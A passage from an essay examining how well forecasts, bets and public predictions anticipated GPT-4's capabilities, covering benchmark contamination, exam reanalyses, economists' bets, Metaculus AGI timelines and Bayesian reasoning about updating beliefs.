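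GPT-4's loss and its results on these programming problems were thus close to what its builders expected, apart from the shortfall on the easiest group. This doesn't settle whether McAleese predicted the loss correctly, because OpenAI's published figure, about 1.2 bits per word, is for its own internal program code, a different kind of text from the one DeepMind used. In his retrospective, McAleese converts that figure to 1.73 in the units of his formula, but it should be about 0.83, since one bit is 0.69 of those units. He wisely left the number out of his comparison.

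Test scores remained harder to predict than the loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, published in June 2024, more than a year after the release, examined why and expressed hope for tests designed to give more predictable results. OpenAI's report contains no advance forecast for MMLU, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff expected GPT-4's score of 86.4%.

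## Exams, bets and written predictions

Most people with opinions about GPT-4 never forecast a benchmark score, but some bet money on what AI would achieve, and others published lists of what the model would or wouldn't do. Both sides cited GPT-4's exam results as evidence, so those results need checking first.

### How good was the bar exam result?

OpenAI's "about 90th percentile" depends on which candidates GPT-4 is compared with. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that a score of 298 comes near the 90th percentile among people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many February candidates have already failed the exam in July, and they score well below the usual standard. Against other groups, his estimates are much lower:

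| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | below 69th percentile | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice part but had doubts about the marking of the essays.

If he is right, GPT-4 did about as well as the average candidate who passed, and its essays were worse than most. It still passed, because its score of 298 is above the pass mark in every state that uses this exam. GPT-3.5's score of 213 would have failed in all of them. The 85-point gain is the same whichever group of candidates GPT-4 is compared with, but the famous gain of 80 percentile points shrinks to at most 62 against first-time candidates.

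### Overlap with the training data, and faults in MMLU

OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data for exam questions by taking three 50-character passages from each question and searching for exact matches. This search would miss reworded questions. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) reported a worrying early test by the programmer Horace He, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming contest site Codeforces, but none of ten recent ones.

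MMLU had been on the internet since 2020, so GPT-4 may well have seen some of it. In *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Deng and colleagues (2023) hid one of the wrong options in MMLU questions and asked models to supply it. GPT-4 produced the exact missing wording 57% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the question, but ChatGPT did so 52% of the time. If the two models had seen nearly the same amount of the test, that exposure explains little of the 16-point gap between GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's MMLU scores.

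Overlap could still have helped GPT-4 beat the forecasts. If 5 points of its 86.4% came from memory, the remaining 81.4% would still beat McAleese's forecast of 78.9% and Hypermind's 72.5%, but not the Metaculus median of about 83%. So a small correction could erase the surprise relative to the best crowd forecast, but Hypermind's forecast would be too low even after a large one.

Errors in MMLU itself have the opposite effect. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates, from an expert recheck of a sample, that 6.5% of the questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key. If GPT-4 scored no better than chance on those questions, it got about 91% of the sound ones right. By the same calculation, McAleese's forecast implies a score of about 83% on the sound questions. He would then have predicted nearly twice as many mistakes on those questions as GPT-4 made, compared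 with about one and a half times as many on the full test. The correction is rough, since some questions with errors can still be answered, but the test's known faults give no reason to consider GPT-4's score less surprising.

### Caplan's midterms

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had won 24 public bets in a row when he tested ChatGPT on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. It scored 31 out of 100, he reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. Matthew Barnett, who had written several of the Metaculus questions on GPT-4, thought AI would soon do much better and offered him a bet.

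Caplan (2023) published the terms of his bet with Barnett in *AI Bet!* By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may attempt each one only once. He will grade the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five, and otherwise Caplan wins $500. Barnett paid his stake in advance and can appeal against unfair grading to another economist.

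Caplan argued from base rates. He claimed that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold, and he saw no reason to treat AI as an exception. One reader replied that someone who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time, but will miss every technology that matters until its importance is obvious to everyone.

GPT-4 took the same midterm in March and scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. Those expectations do not meet the standard for a careful forecast because he wrote them down only after seeing the result, but they fit the bet he had made in January. With a 50% chance of an A on each exam, and assuming the exams are independent, an AI would get at least five As out of six with probability

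6 × 0.5⁵ × 0.5 + 0.5⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 11%

By his own account, he started with about an 89% chance of winning. After seeing GPT-4's answers, he put it at 10 to 15%. He did not concede, since he could still get lucky and inflation was reducing the value of what he might have to repay.

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4's training data included his January blog post, which contained the answers. Friends who knew the field told him that it didn't. To make sure, he tested GPT-4 on the midterm for a new course. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, as Caplan (2023) reported on 3 April in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. This exam couldn't have been in the training data, though his published articles could still have helped with questions about his own views.

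Steven Landsburg, another economist, got a very different result when he tested the models on nine questions from his recent final exams for second-year students at the University of Rochester. ChatGPT scored 0 and GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90, according to his *GPT-4 Fails Economics*.

| Exam | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan, labour economics | 31/100 | 73/100 |
| The same exam, run and graded by Barnett | not tested | 66/100 |
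| Caplan, new course on public policy | not tested | 74/90 |
| Landsburg, questions from final exams | 0/90 | 4/90 |

The types of question explain much of the difference. Several of Caplan's questions ask what a particular author argued, or need one standard idea. Landsburg's usually have a trap. In one, the government hands out coffee to 100 people queuing for raspberries. Each cup costs $1, but the people in the queue value it at only 75 cents. GPT-4 multiplied the 25-cent difference by 100 and put the social cost at $25, overlooking how people would respond. Landsburg's answer is $100, because free coffee attracts more people to the queue until the extra waiting cancels out the coffee's value.

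The scores also depend on the grading. One reader called Caplan's marking "capricious and arbitrary", and another complained that he had taken marks off GPT-4 for disagreeing with his politics. Landsburg left a condition out of one question and made an arithmetic mistake in his own answer to it, but marking that question generously would have raised GPT-4's total to only 14 out of 90.

Barnett ran the labour economics exam separately, without hints, and published the result in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. His total was close to Caplan's, even though GPT-4's answers were not consistent between the two runs. One question asks whether evidence of severe flaws in the credit market would make a selfish person more eager to stay in education. GPT-4 answered yes in Barnett's run, and he gave it full marks. In the run that Caplan graded, it answered no and got 4 out of 10.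 Both runs missed that restricting the supply of car mechanics, without lowering the quality of their work, raises their wages.

The economics exams are therefore evidence that GPT-4 did much better than Caplan expected, since he had recorded his scepticism and had a baseline score from ChatGPT on the same exam. They are much weaker evidence of how GPT-4 compares with economics students in general. Caplan's chances of winning his bet had not recovered by February 2025. A copy of the Manifold page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?* from that month lists a related market that gives him a 7% chance.

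### A bet conceded two days after the release

Barnett had also bet against rapid progress. In April 2022, a LessWrong post claimed that there was more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu thought this overstated, and offered to bet against it in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They chose seven milestones:

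- more than 80% on every one of MMLU's 57 subjects
- a training run using more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent
- more than 90% on MATH without a calculator
- more than 80% on the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot that can wash dishes and put them away reliably at near-human speed
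- a Tesla that drives itself with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The two men offered two bets. The first was that no more than one of these would happen by the start of 2026, and Tomás B. accepted it, with each side staking $500. The second extended the date to the start of 2030, and Nathan Helm-Burger accepted it, staking $1,500 against their $500.

Barnett conceded the bet on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI announced GPT-4, although no one could show that the model had met any of the bet's milestones. His concession is therefore not a clear case of a new model convincing a sceptic. He doubted that GPT-4 had passed 80% in every MMLU subject, despite its high average. Its estimated training compute is nearly 50,000 times smaller than the figure in the bet.

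He had changed his mind long before. After Google's Minerva did well on MATH in the summer of 2022, he cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the other. In December he wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022) that using ChatGPT had persuaded him that language models could reason over long sequences better than he had believed. He thought ChatGPT had shown him what GPT-3 could already do with the right prompting, rather than a great new ability. LessWrong's links suggest that he posted his detailed retrospective on the bet at 02:10 UTC on 14 March, probably some hours before the announcement. He began it by saying that he had "already updated towards short timelines months ago".

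The retrospective is mostly about how badly he had chosen the milestones, though he still thought he had been right about the dishes. He estimated that 80% of the problems in MATH need only a standard method, and he had not known that the previous record of 6.9% came from a small model, a fine-tuned GPT-2. On APPS, a program could pass all the tests without being correct. The Tesla milestone was less demanding than he had intended, because most drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime.

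GPT-4 could therefore have surprised Barnett only a little when it came out, so his concession is poor evidence that the model beat expectations. Conceding was still a sound decision, because AI systems reached the benchmark and mathematics milestones within about three years, though not the two involving robots and cars. Besiroglu waited longer and conceded on 23 December 2023.

The fact that so few people with short timelines took the bet is also weak evidence, though some readers had found it telling. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no reason to accept an even-money bet unless they think the milestones are much more likely than that. And someone who expects a catastrophe before 2030 gains little from being paid in 2030.

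### Gary Marcus's seven predictions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, published "seven dark predictions" in his December 2022 essay *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. The essay argues that a model built like GPT-3 cannot form internal models of how the world works, and so will not understand things abstractly. *Communications of the ACM* republished it.

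His first prediction was that GPT-4 would be "reckless and hard to control" and would still make many stupid errors that nobody could fully foresee. This came true. GPT-4's two opposite answers to the same economics question are a small example. He also expected it to keep inventing facts fluently. The day after the release, Robert_AIZI (2023) pointed out in a LessWrong post, *GPT-4: What we (I) know about it*, that GPT-4's factual accuracy in OpenAI's own tests only just passed 80% in a few categories.

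His claim about the design was weaker. Citing rumours, he said that GPT-4 had essentially the same architecture as GPT-3. But GPT-4 accepted images, which GPT-3 did not, and if the leaks of 2023 are right, it was also a mixture of experts, unlike GPT-3. The word "essentially" makes his claim easier to defend, since both models are still networks trained to predict the next token.

Marcus correctly expected GPT-4 to be better at faking term papers. His main claim was that greater size alone would not make it reliable, which is narrower than predicting that it would be bad. This would have been sound advice for an organisation deciding in March 2023 whether to let the model work unsupervised.

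Marcus's list is less useful for measuring surprise because it contains no numbers, so readers can't tell how few errors would have proved him wrong. He evidently thought the list had held up. As GPT-5 approached, he offered "7 predictions that might sound familiar" in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, and the first was almost word for word the same as before. He also guaranteed that GPT-5 would be a lot better than GPT-4 and would blow people's minds. His prediction of stupid errors was therefore compatible with almost any amount of progress, including much more than forecasters had expected.

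### "It won't be very useful"

The blogger nostalgebraist refused to forecast GPT-4's abilities, but in late 2022 he predicted that it would not be very useful. In *gpt-4 prediction*, he expected businesses to use it for roughly the same kinds and amounts of work as GPT-3 for at least a year after its commercial release. At the time, businesses mostly used GPT-3 for marketing copy, training data for smaller programs and some help with coding.

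His reasons were mostly about usability rather than the model's intelligence. He thought OpenAI was a superb research laboratory that was bad at designing products, and that nobody yet knew how to use language models well. He compared this to selling nuclear fission through a control panel with thousands of unlabelled knobs. He thought training a model to behave like a helpful assistant would attract new users but hide how hard it was to use for serious work.

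He left the prediction deliberately loose but added one clear test. OpenAI expected dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and 2024, and he said that, barring some edge cases, only one of the two forecasts would come true. Reuters had reported in December 2022 that the company expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. By the end of 2023, press reports put its revenue at well over $1 billion a year. He was wrong by his own test, and very wrong about the amount of use.

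He has a better case about the kind of use. He had said that he would be refuted by a model that could write good, publishable novels or do everything expected of a junior programmer, with several industries changing as a result. GPT-4 did not do that in its first year. Much of the money also came from ChatGPT subscriptions, so it doesn't show that businesses were getting something fundamentally new from GPT-4. He was wrong to assume that a product without a revolutionary use would not find many more customers for ordinary uses.

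He also explained why he had not answered the question "What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do?" in a LessWrong thread. He had been tempted to say Morse code, because no earlier GPT model could understand it, including the newest ones, which he had checked himself. He expected some future model to learn it but had no idea whether GPT-4 would be big enough, so he decided that people would learn nothing about him or GPT-4 from whether his answer was right.

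Dismissing the thread because one answer is close to a coin toss is too harsh. Fifty answers with a probability for each would let readers see whether people tended to underrate the model. Without probabilities, the thread is hard to score fairly. People could also do well by naming something trivial that the model fails at, since models often fail at odd things. GPT-4's poor score on the AMC 10 would have been a good answer.

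### The Monty Fall puzzle

Traders on Manifold made the opposite mistake. They bet on whether GPT-4 would solve a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original puzzle, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three.

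In the "Monty Fall" version, the host slips and accidentally opens one of the other doors, revealing a goat. The player's first choice is right one time in three, and the accident then always reveals a goat. The first choice is wrong two times in three, but the accident then reveals a goat only half the time, which is also one time in three overall. The two cases are equally likely, so switching makes no difference. It is hard to notice that the host's knowledge matters, because nearly everything written about the puzzle recommends switching.

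The price of "yes" rose before GPT-4's release. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, by a Manifold employee, calls the rise possibly the most consistent upward trend he had seen on the site. When GPT-4 came out, it got the puzzle wrong. One commenter reported no correct answers in seven attempts, and another reported none in ten. If those attempts were independent, a model that succeeded one time in six would have less than a 5% chance of failing all seventeen.

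Some of the traders' confidence came from good evidence. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had solved the puzzle in its "precise" mode, and many people assumed that GPT-4 would be more powerful than Bing. Bing was already running on GPT-4, so the same underlying model had solved the puzzle in one product but failed in the other. Nobody in the discussion knew exactly why. One commenter suggested randomness in how ChatGPT chose its words, but then noted that random errors should still have left some answers correct. Another found that GPT-4 gave the correct solution every time it was asked whether it was sure.

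The traders were therefore wrong about the question they had bet on but nearly right about the model, which gave a confident wrong answer at first and the right one when the user asked for a second look. This supports a point in nostalgebraist's post that whether a model "can" do a task may depend on details of wording that should be irrelevant.

### Was the public disappointed?

Altman had said in January that people were "begging to be disappointed", but some recorded reactions showed delight. Caplan called GPT-4's second A "Biblical" and compared himself to doubting Thomas. The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), whose headline continues, "Then he tested ChatGPT", reported his change of mind.

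Some of the field's closest followers were less impressed. When Robert_AIZI wrote that capabilities were improving "without slowing", the commenter hold_my_fish disagreed. GPT-3 came one year after GPT-2, and GPT-4 came three years after GPT-3, so if the two steps were about equally large, progress had slowed to a third of its earlier speed. It seemed to him that the second step was no larger than the first and possibly smaller.

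The argument depends on how the gaps between releases are measured. GPT-2 appeared in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020, so the gaps are closer to 15 and 34 months, and by the same reasoning progress was a little under half as fast as before. hold_my_fish also admitted having no objective way to compare the steps, and that somebody looking at the bar exam would see an acceleration instead. Robert_AIZI replied that he should have written "without hitting a wall", and hold_my_fish accepted that.

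The writer gwern, who had long argued that larger models would be more capable, was also puzzled, because GPT-4 looked to him like the obvious follow-up one might have predicted in May 2020. He could not see in it three years of work by so many good researchers. He wondered whether OpenAI was hiding a major advance or had wasted a lot of effort on a failed mixture-of-experts design. If the leaks are right, OpenAI used such a design successfully.

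Neither of them was disappointed that GPT-4 had fewer than 100 trillion parameters. Its size was still secret, and the discussion under Robert_AIZI's post doesn't mention the 100-trillion rumour. Other hype was about quality. In a post of 22 November 2022, preserved in gwern's *'GPT-4' directory*, someone reported that several people who had used GPT-4 all said it was "uncanny how good it is". That was too vague to score, but Caplan would have agreed with it by April.

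These opinions come from a few bloggers and forum users, and people who write about AI online are hardly typical. Still, they suggest that Altman was wrong about how people would react. People who compared GPT-4 with ChatGPT were mostly impressed, and those who were disappointed were comparing it with what they had hoped for since 2020.

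## From surprise to belief: how much the release should have changed anyone's mind

GPT-4 could surprise someone without giving them reason to think AI was advancing faster. McAleese had wrongly assumed a dense network, so he had to revise his view of the design, but not necessarily of the pace of progress. How much a surprise should change someone's beliefs depends on how probable the outcome was under each of the competing views.

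### Two hypotheses

Suppose there are only two views, that progress is slow and that it is fast. Bayes' rule then says

odds on fast after = odds on fast before × P(release | fast) / P(release | slow)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if progress is fast divided by its probability if progress is slow. Suppose those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3 for a release like GPT-4's, which makes the ratio 2 and doubles the odds of "fast". A sceptic who gave "fast" 10% moves from odds of 1:9 to 2:9, or 18%. An enthusiast at 80% moves from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89%. Everyone who accepts those two likelihoods moves up, by an amount that depends on their prior, unless they were already certain.

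With two hypotheses, one release can rightly move two people in opposite directions only if they disagree about the likelihoods, which probably happens a lot. Someone who believed the rumour of 100 trillion parameters might think that fast progress would have produced something far bigger by March 2023, and that a model like GPT-4 was therefore more likely if progress was slow. For that person the ratio is below 1, and the release is evidence against fast progress.

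### Three hypotheses

With three hypotheses, people can agree on every likelihood and still revise their beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose progress is slow, medium or fast, and number these speeds 1, 2 and 3. Suppose also that a release like GPT-4's has a probability of 0.1 if progress is slow, 0.6 if it is medium and 0.1 if it is fast. These numbers are illustrative. The low probability for fast progress assumes that it would usually have brought something more impressive.

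A cautious forecaster starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three speeds. Multiplying each by its likelihood gives 0.06, 0.18 and 0.01, which add up to 0.25. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities. A believer in the hype starts with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and updates the same way.

| | Slow (1) | Medium (2) | Fast (3) | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious forecaster, before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
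| Cautious forecaster, after | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| Believer in the hype, before | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.6 |
| Believer in the hype, after | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 2.3 |

The cautious forecaster now expects faster progress and the believer expects slower progress. Neither has made a mistake. The release favours "medium", which lies between their two expectations, so both move towards it. With these likelihoods the change can be written as

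change in mean = 0.5 × P(medium) × (2 − mean) / P(release)

where 0.5 is the gap between 0.6 and 0.1, and the probabilities and the mean on the right are those from before the release. Anyone whose mean was below 2 moves up, and anyone whose mean was above 2 moves down.

The two people move in the same direction if the question is yes-or-no. Both now think it less likely that progress is fast and more likely that it is at least medium. A yes-or-no question reduces the three hypotheses to two, although people with different priors may then also disagree about how likely the evidence is if the combined answer is true. People who agree about the evidence can therefore argue for a long time about whether GPT-4 "showed that AI is speeding up".

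The fall in the believer's mean also depends on the low likelihood for "fast". If we raise that likelihood from 0.1 and change nothing else, the release no longer lowers the mean once the likelihood passes about 0.31. Someone who thought fast progress had a one-in-three chance of producing a model like GPT-4 had no reason to expect slower progress after seeing it.

GPT-4's measured surprises only partly fit this pattern, because the sign of a surprise changes only when the outcome falls between the baselines. That happened with parameter count, where 1.8 trillion is far above McAleese's 200 billion and far below the rumour. But the MMLU result was higher than every careful forecast for 2023, so the surprise is positive whichever of those forecasts is the baseline.

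### Objections

The rumour was about GPT-4's size, while most of the careful forecasts were about dates or scores, so the two can't be compared directly. A person could consistently have believed that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters and score 83% on MMLU. But there are also recorded forecasts of the parameter count, and those erred in the opposite direction from the rumour.

The rumour can't be turned into a predicted score without knowing how much text the model was supposed to learn from. With GPT-3's amount of text, McAleese's line would put such a model at about 63% on MMLU, and GPT-4 scored 23 points higher. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the same line gives about 110%, an impossible score that only means the model would be beyond the range the test can measure.

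Hype doesn't come with probabilities, so nobody can calculate what the rumour's believers should have thought on 15 March 2023. But it takes less information to work out which way they should have changed their minds than by how much. In the three-speed example, we only need to know whether a person's average expectation was above or below "medium", and those who wrote that GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy" were presumably above it. Some people who passed the picture on may have had no definite belief to revise.

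There are reasons to prefer some baselines to others, and once one is fixed, whether the model was larger or smaller than expected is a matter of fact. If any baseline would do, surprise would be uninformative. A reader who averaged two careful forecasts of the model's size, 3.6 trillion and 200 billion parameters, on a logarithmic scale would have expected about 850 billion, so 1.8 trillion is larger than expected. Giving some weight to the rumour as well raises the expectation, which reaches 1.8 trillion at a weight of about 16%, so only a reader who trusted the rumour more than that should have found the model small.

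A weight of 16% is hard to justify for a second-hand remark that Altman had denied. Unlike Metaculus' forecasts on AI, which have a record of beating base rates, the rumour has no track record.

A recorded forecast can still be a bad baseline. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander (2023) graded two surveys in which AI researchers estimated when machines would reach various milestones. By his count, the 352 respondents in 2016 predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The organisers repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly new respondents, and this time nine milestones came sooner than the median answer and none came later. Some of the nine had already happened before the survey, which may have confused respondents, but ChatGPT met five others within about three months of it. Respondents had expected those five to take four to ten years.

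The language models of 2022 and 2023 far exceeded the forecasts in that second survey. Much of the gap reflects how poorly informed the respondents were, since they had predicted 2027 for a computer poker victory that happened in 2019. The fact that the models beat these forecasts is therefore only weak evidence that AI progress sped up.

### Months without a release

Someone who would treat GPT-4's arrival as a sign of faster progress must treat each month without it as a sign of slower progress. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a person's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later. The two effects usually differ in size.

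If the chance of a release in any month were 10% under fast progress and 5% under slow progress, a release would double the odds that progress is fast. Someone who started at 50% should then move to 67%. A month without a release would multiply the odds by 0.90/0.95, a barely noticeable change from 50% to 48.6%. But after twelve such months the person should be at 34%, and a release would then raise that only to 51%. Someone who ignored the empty months and counted only the release would be at 67%.

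*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a blog post, applies the same calculation to the risk of a nuclear strike. One theory gives a 2% chance that Vladimir Putin will use a nuclear weapon each time the West sends Ukraine a new kind of weapon, and the other gives no chance. Someone who starts out thinking the theories equally likely should still give the first a 48.5% chance after three deliveries without a nuclear strike. It would take about 54 such deliveries to bring that down to 25%. One quiet month should change people's minds only a little, but they can easily make the mistake of never adding up those small changes.

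In the spring of 2023, two LessWrong users argued about whether people in the community revise their timelines (their estimates of how soon advanced AI will arrive) in both directions. LGS complained of never having seen a member say that an AI result was less impressive than expected and lengthen their timelines. LGS took conservation of expected evidence to mean, roughly, that one should be equally likely to update in either direction. Veedrac replied that the balance holds only for the average over possible observations, and that even a perfectly calibrated person should expect to shorten their timelines around releases and lengthen them around non-releases.

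Veedrac was right about the rule, and LGS accepted the point for the usual case. But LGS argued that GPT-4 was different because everyone had expected it around February and it came roughly on time, especially if one counts Bing. On this view, the release itself was not news, and the only question was whether the model was better or worse than expected. This is a good argument for anyone who had expected a release in February. The Metaculus crowd, however, gave even odds in February for a release by May, so the date still gave its forecasters some information.

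LGS had also predicted that GPT-4 would work out how many times a circle and a triangle can cross, but would fail a puzzle about the wet streak left by an ice cube melting on a swinging string. After the release, LGS reported that both predictions had come true and asked whether Veedrac, who had been willing to bet on GPT-4 over such questions, was now lengthening their timelines. Veedrac wanted to try more questions first. That seems reasonable, since several readers had disputed the intended answer to the ice cube puzzle, and one puzzle is weak evidence anyway.

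Veedrac was also a counterexample to the complaint. Progress seemed slower than they had expected for a good while after October 2020, and they lengthened their timelines. LGS named other occasions when people should have lengthened theirs, such as the failure of self-driving cars to replace truck drivers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, remembered the mood around 2016 differently. He had given about 60% to a self-driving taxi service in roughly ten large American cities by mid-2023, had bet on it at even odds, and had found many more sceptics than optimists. Neither side could show what "people" had expected without a record like his bets.

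### Updates one can see coming

Eight weeks after GPT-4's release, Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) described how many people who had not worried that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe become much more worried after trying a new model such as GPT-4. Carlsmith, who was working for Open Philanthropy, thought this reasonable if the model was better than they had expected, but not if they had expected it to be about that good, because then they could have worried in advance.

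He begins by correcting LGS's misunderstanding. If you are 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you should be 99% sure that your confidence will rise by one point. The 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points offsets that likely rise.

His main example concerns GPT-6, then an imaginary model. Someone gives 80% to its being "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The present estimate must be

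0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Carlsmith suspects that many people don't reason like this. Asked today, they say that a scary GPT-6 would raise their probability of catastrophe to 20%, which makes their present estimate 18%. Then the model arrives, they react viscerally, and their estimate jumps to 50%. Such a person can lose money predictably. They would agree now to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, on condition that GPT-6 turns out scary, because they expect to value the ticket at $20 in that case. When the time comes, they value it at $50 but must sell it for $30.

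His essay also gives a simple limit. You should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that your probability for something will rise to x times its current value or more. For example, a doubling should never seem more than 50% likely. If you are at 10% and think it 60% likely that you will later be at 20% or more, your average later belief is at least 12%, which contradicts your current 10%.

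Steinhardt's MMLU forecast gave about a 34% chance to a record of at least 86.4%, GPT-4's score. For someone who shared that forecast, learning that the record had reached that level could multiply the probability of any other claim by at most 1/0.34, or about 2.9. A 10% belief that AI will soon transform the economy could rise to 29%, but only if such a score would be certain were the claim true. If the score would have a 60% chance in that case, the belief should rise to about 18%.

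Carlsmith applied the rule to himself. In 2021 he had put the risk of catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of system would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied that once such systems existed, he would be about 92% confident of surviving them, and on reflection he did not expect to feel that confident. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate of the risk. Under the rule, he should have thought this less than 50% likely, and he concedes that he may have been wrong before.

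Some reasonable people should still expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which you are drifting down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. You should expect to pass the first mile without seeing a sign, and your risk will then be 10%, even though you will probably survive. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely, and probably safe, is in a similar position. GPT-4 might worry them a little more, as would another stretch of river without the sign. But in the example the risk rises only from 8% to 10%, and someone who jumps to 50% has either learned something new about the waterfall or had the wrong number before.

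He advises people whose earlier number was wrong to admit it and change it at once, rather than move slowly towards the right answer to look consistent. This limits what one can conclude from a large update after GPT-4. A person who went from 1% to 20% in a week broke the rule at some point, but the mistake may have been the original estimate rather than the update.

### How Metaculus' AGI dates moved

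Many people revised their predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in these years, and two Metaculus questions show when. The easier one requires a single system that can, among other things, do the mathematics part of the SAT and explore every room of an old video game. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also requires robotic skills, expert knowledge and a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine.

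The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives readings from just after GPT-4's release and from about a year earlier. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an article about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, gives two readings from a month before ChatGPT came out.

| Date of reading | Easier question, median | Harder question, median |
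|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Just after GPT-4's release | January 2026 | October 2031 |

Between spring 2022 and the weeks after GPT-4's release, the forecast date for the easier question moved nearly 17 years earlier. About 14 of those years, or more than four fifths of the shift, had already come off by the end of October 2022. The date for the harder question moved nearly 26 years earlier, with about 17 of those years, or two thirds, coming off by the end of October. The rest of each shift covers ChatGPT's release as well as GPT-4's, so GPT-4's own share must be smaller still, unless ChatGPT had moved the dates later. Alexander looked at the whole curve for the easier question and concluded that neither release had affected it very much.

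Counting in calendar years makes the early changes in the forecasts look bigger than they do as a proportion of the remaining wait. The expected wait for the easier system was about 20 years in spring 2022, between five and six that October, and under three after GPT-4. For the harder system it was about 35 years, then 18, then 8 or 9, so it halved once before the end of October and again afterwards. In proportional terms, the last few months before and around GPT-4's release account for a substantial part of the change, though still not most of it for the easier system.

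The steep fall came around April 2022, and Alexander reports that most commenters on Metaculus attributed it to Google, which had just published PaLM. In May its sister company DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. One forecaster said that the PaLM results were predictable but still removed uncertainty. That is a legitimate reason to update, but under the rule, a result that nearly everyone expected can't justify bringing a date forward by a decade. Another forecaster thought that the old date had been wildly wrong and the crowd was finally correcting it. That explanation fits the size of the fall better, and such a correction follows Carlsmith's advice.

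Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, suggested that big announcements prompt people to reconsider their views, so their beliefs change at the time of an event but not because of it. Barnett had done that thinking earlier and changed his mind months before GPT-4. The median may also have shifted because new forecasters joined and predicted earlier dates. By one forum user's count, the number of forecasters on the easier question grew from 284 to 354 in about a month that spring.

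Before the forecast dates moved earlier, they had been moving later. Alexander read the median for the easier question as 2033 after GPT-3, and another forum user put its peak at 2047, in October 2021. That user wondered whether the dates had moved later because GPT-4 had not been announced, and whether forecasters then treated PaLM as a substitute. If so, forecasters were pushing their dates later because an expected model had not appeared, which LGS said nobody did. But a delay of about a year is weak evidence for moving the date about 14 years later, and plenty of other research was appearing. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023), gwern remarked that 2021 had been full of results showing that larger models worked better, and could not explain why the curve reversed at the end of that year. Another commenter thought the data were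 too noisy to identify the month when it reversed.

The same thread contains a warning against reading too much into such a curve. One commenter fitted a straight line to the harder question's predicted dates, which were falling by 5.5 years per year, and extended it to the point where the predicted date for AGI would equal the current date. That point was October 2025, or Halloween 2023 using only data since the start of 2022. Somebody replied that the choice of model can settle the conclusion in advance. AGI did not arrive by Halloween 2023, and a February 2025 copy of Metaculus' question shows a median of April 2030.

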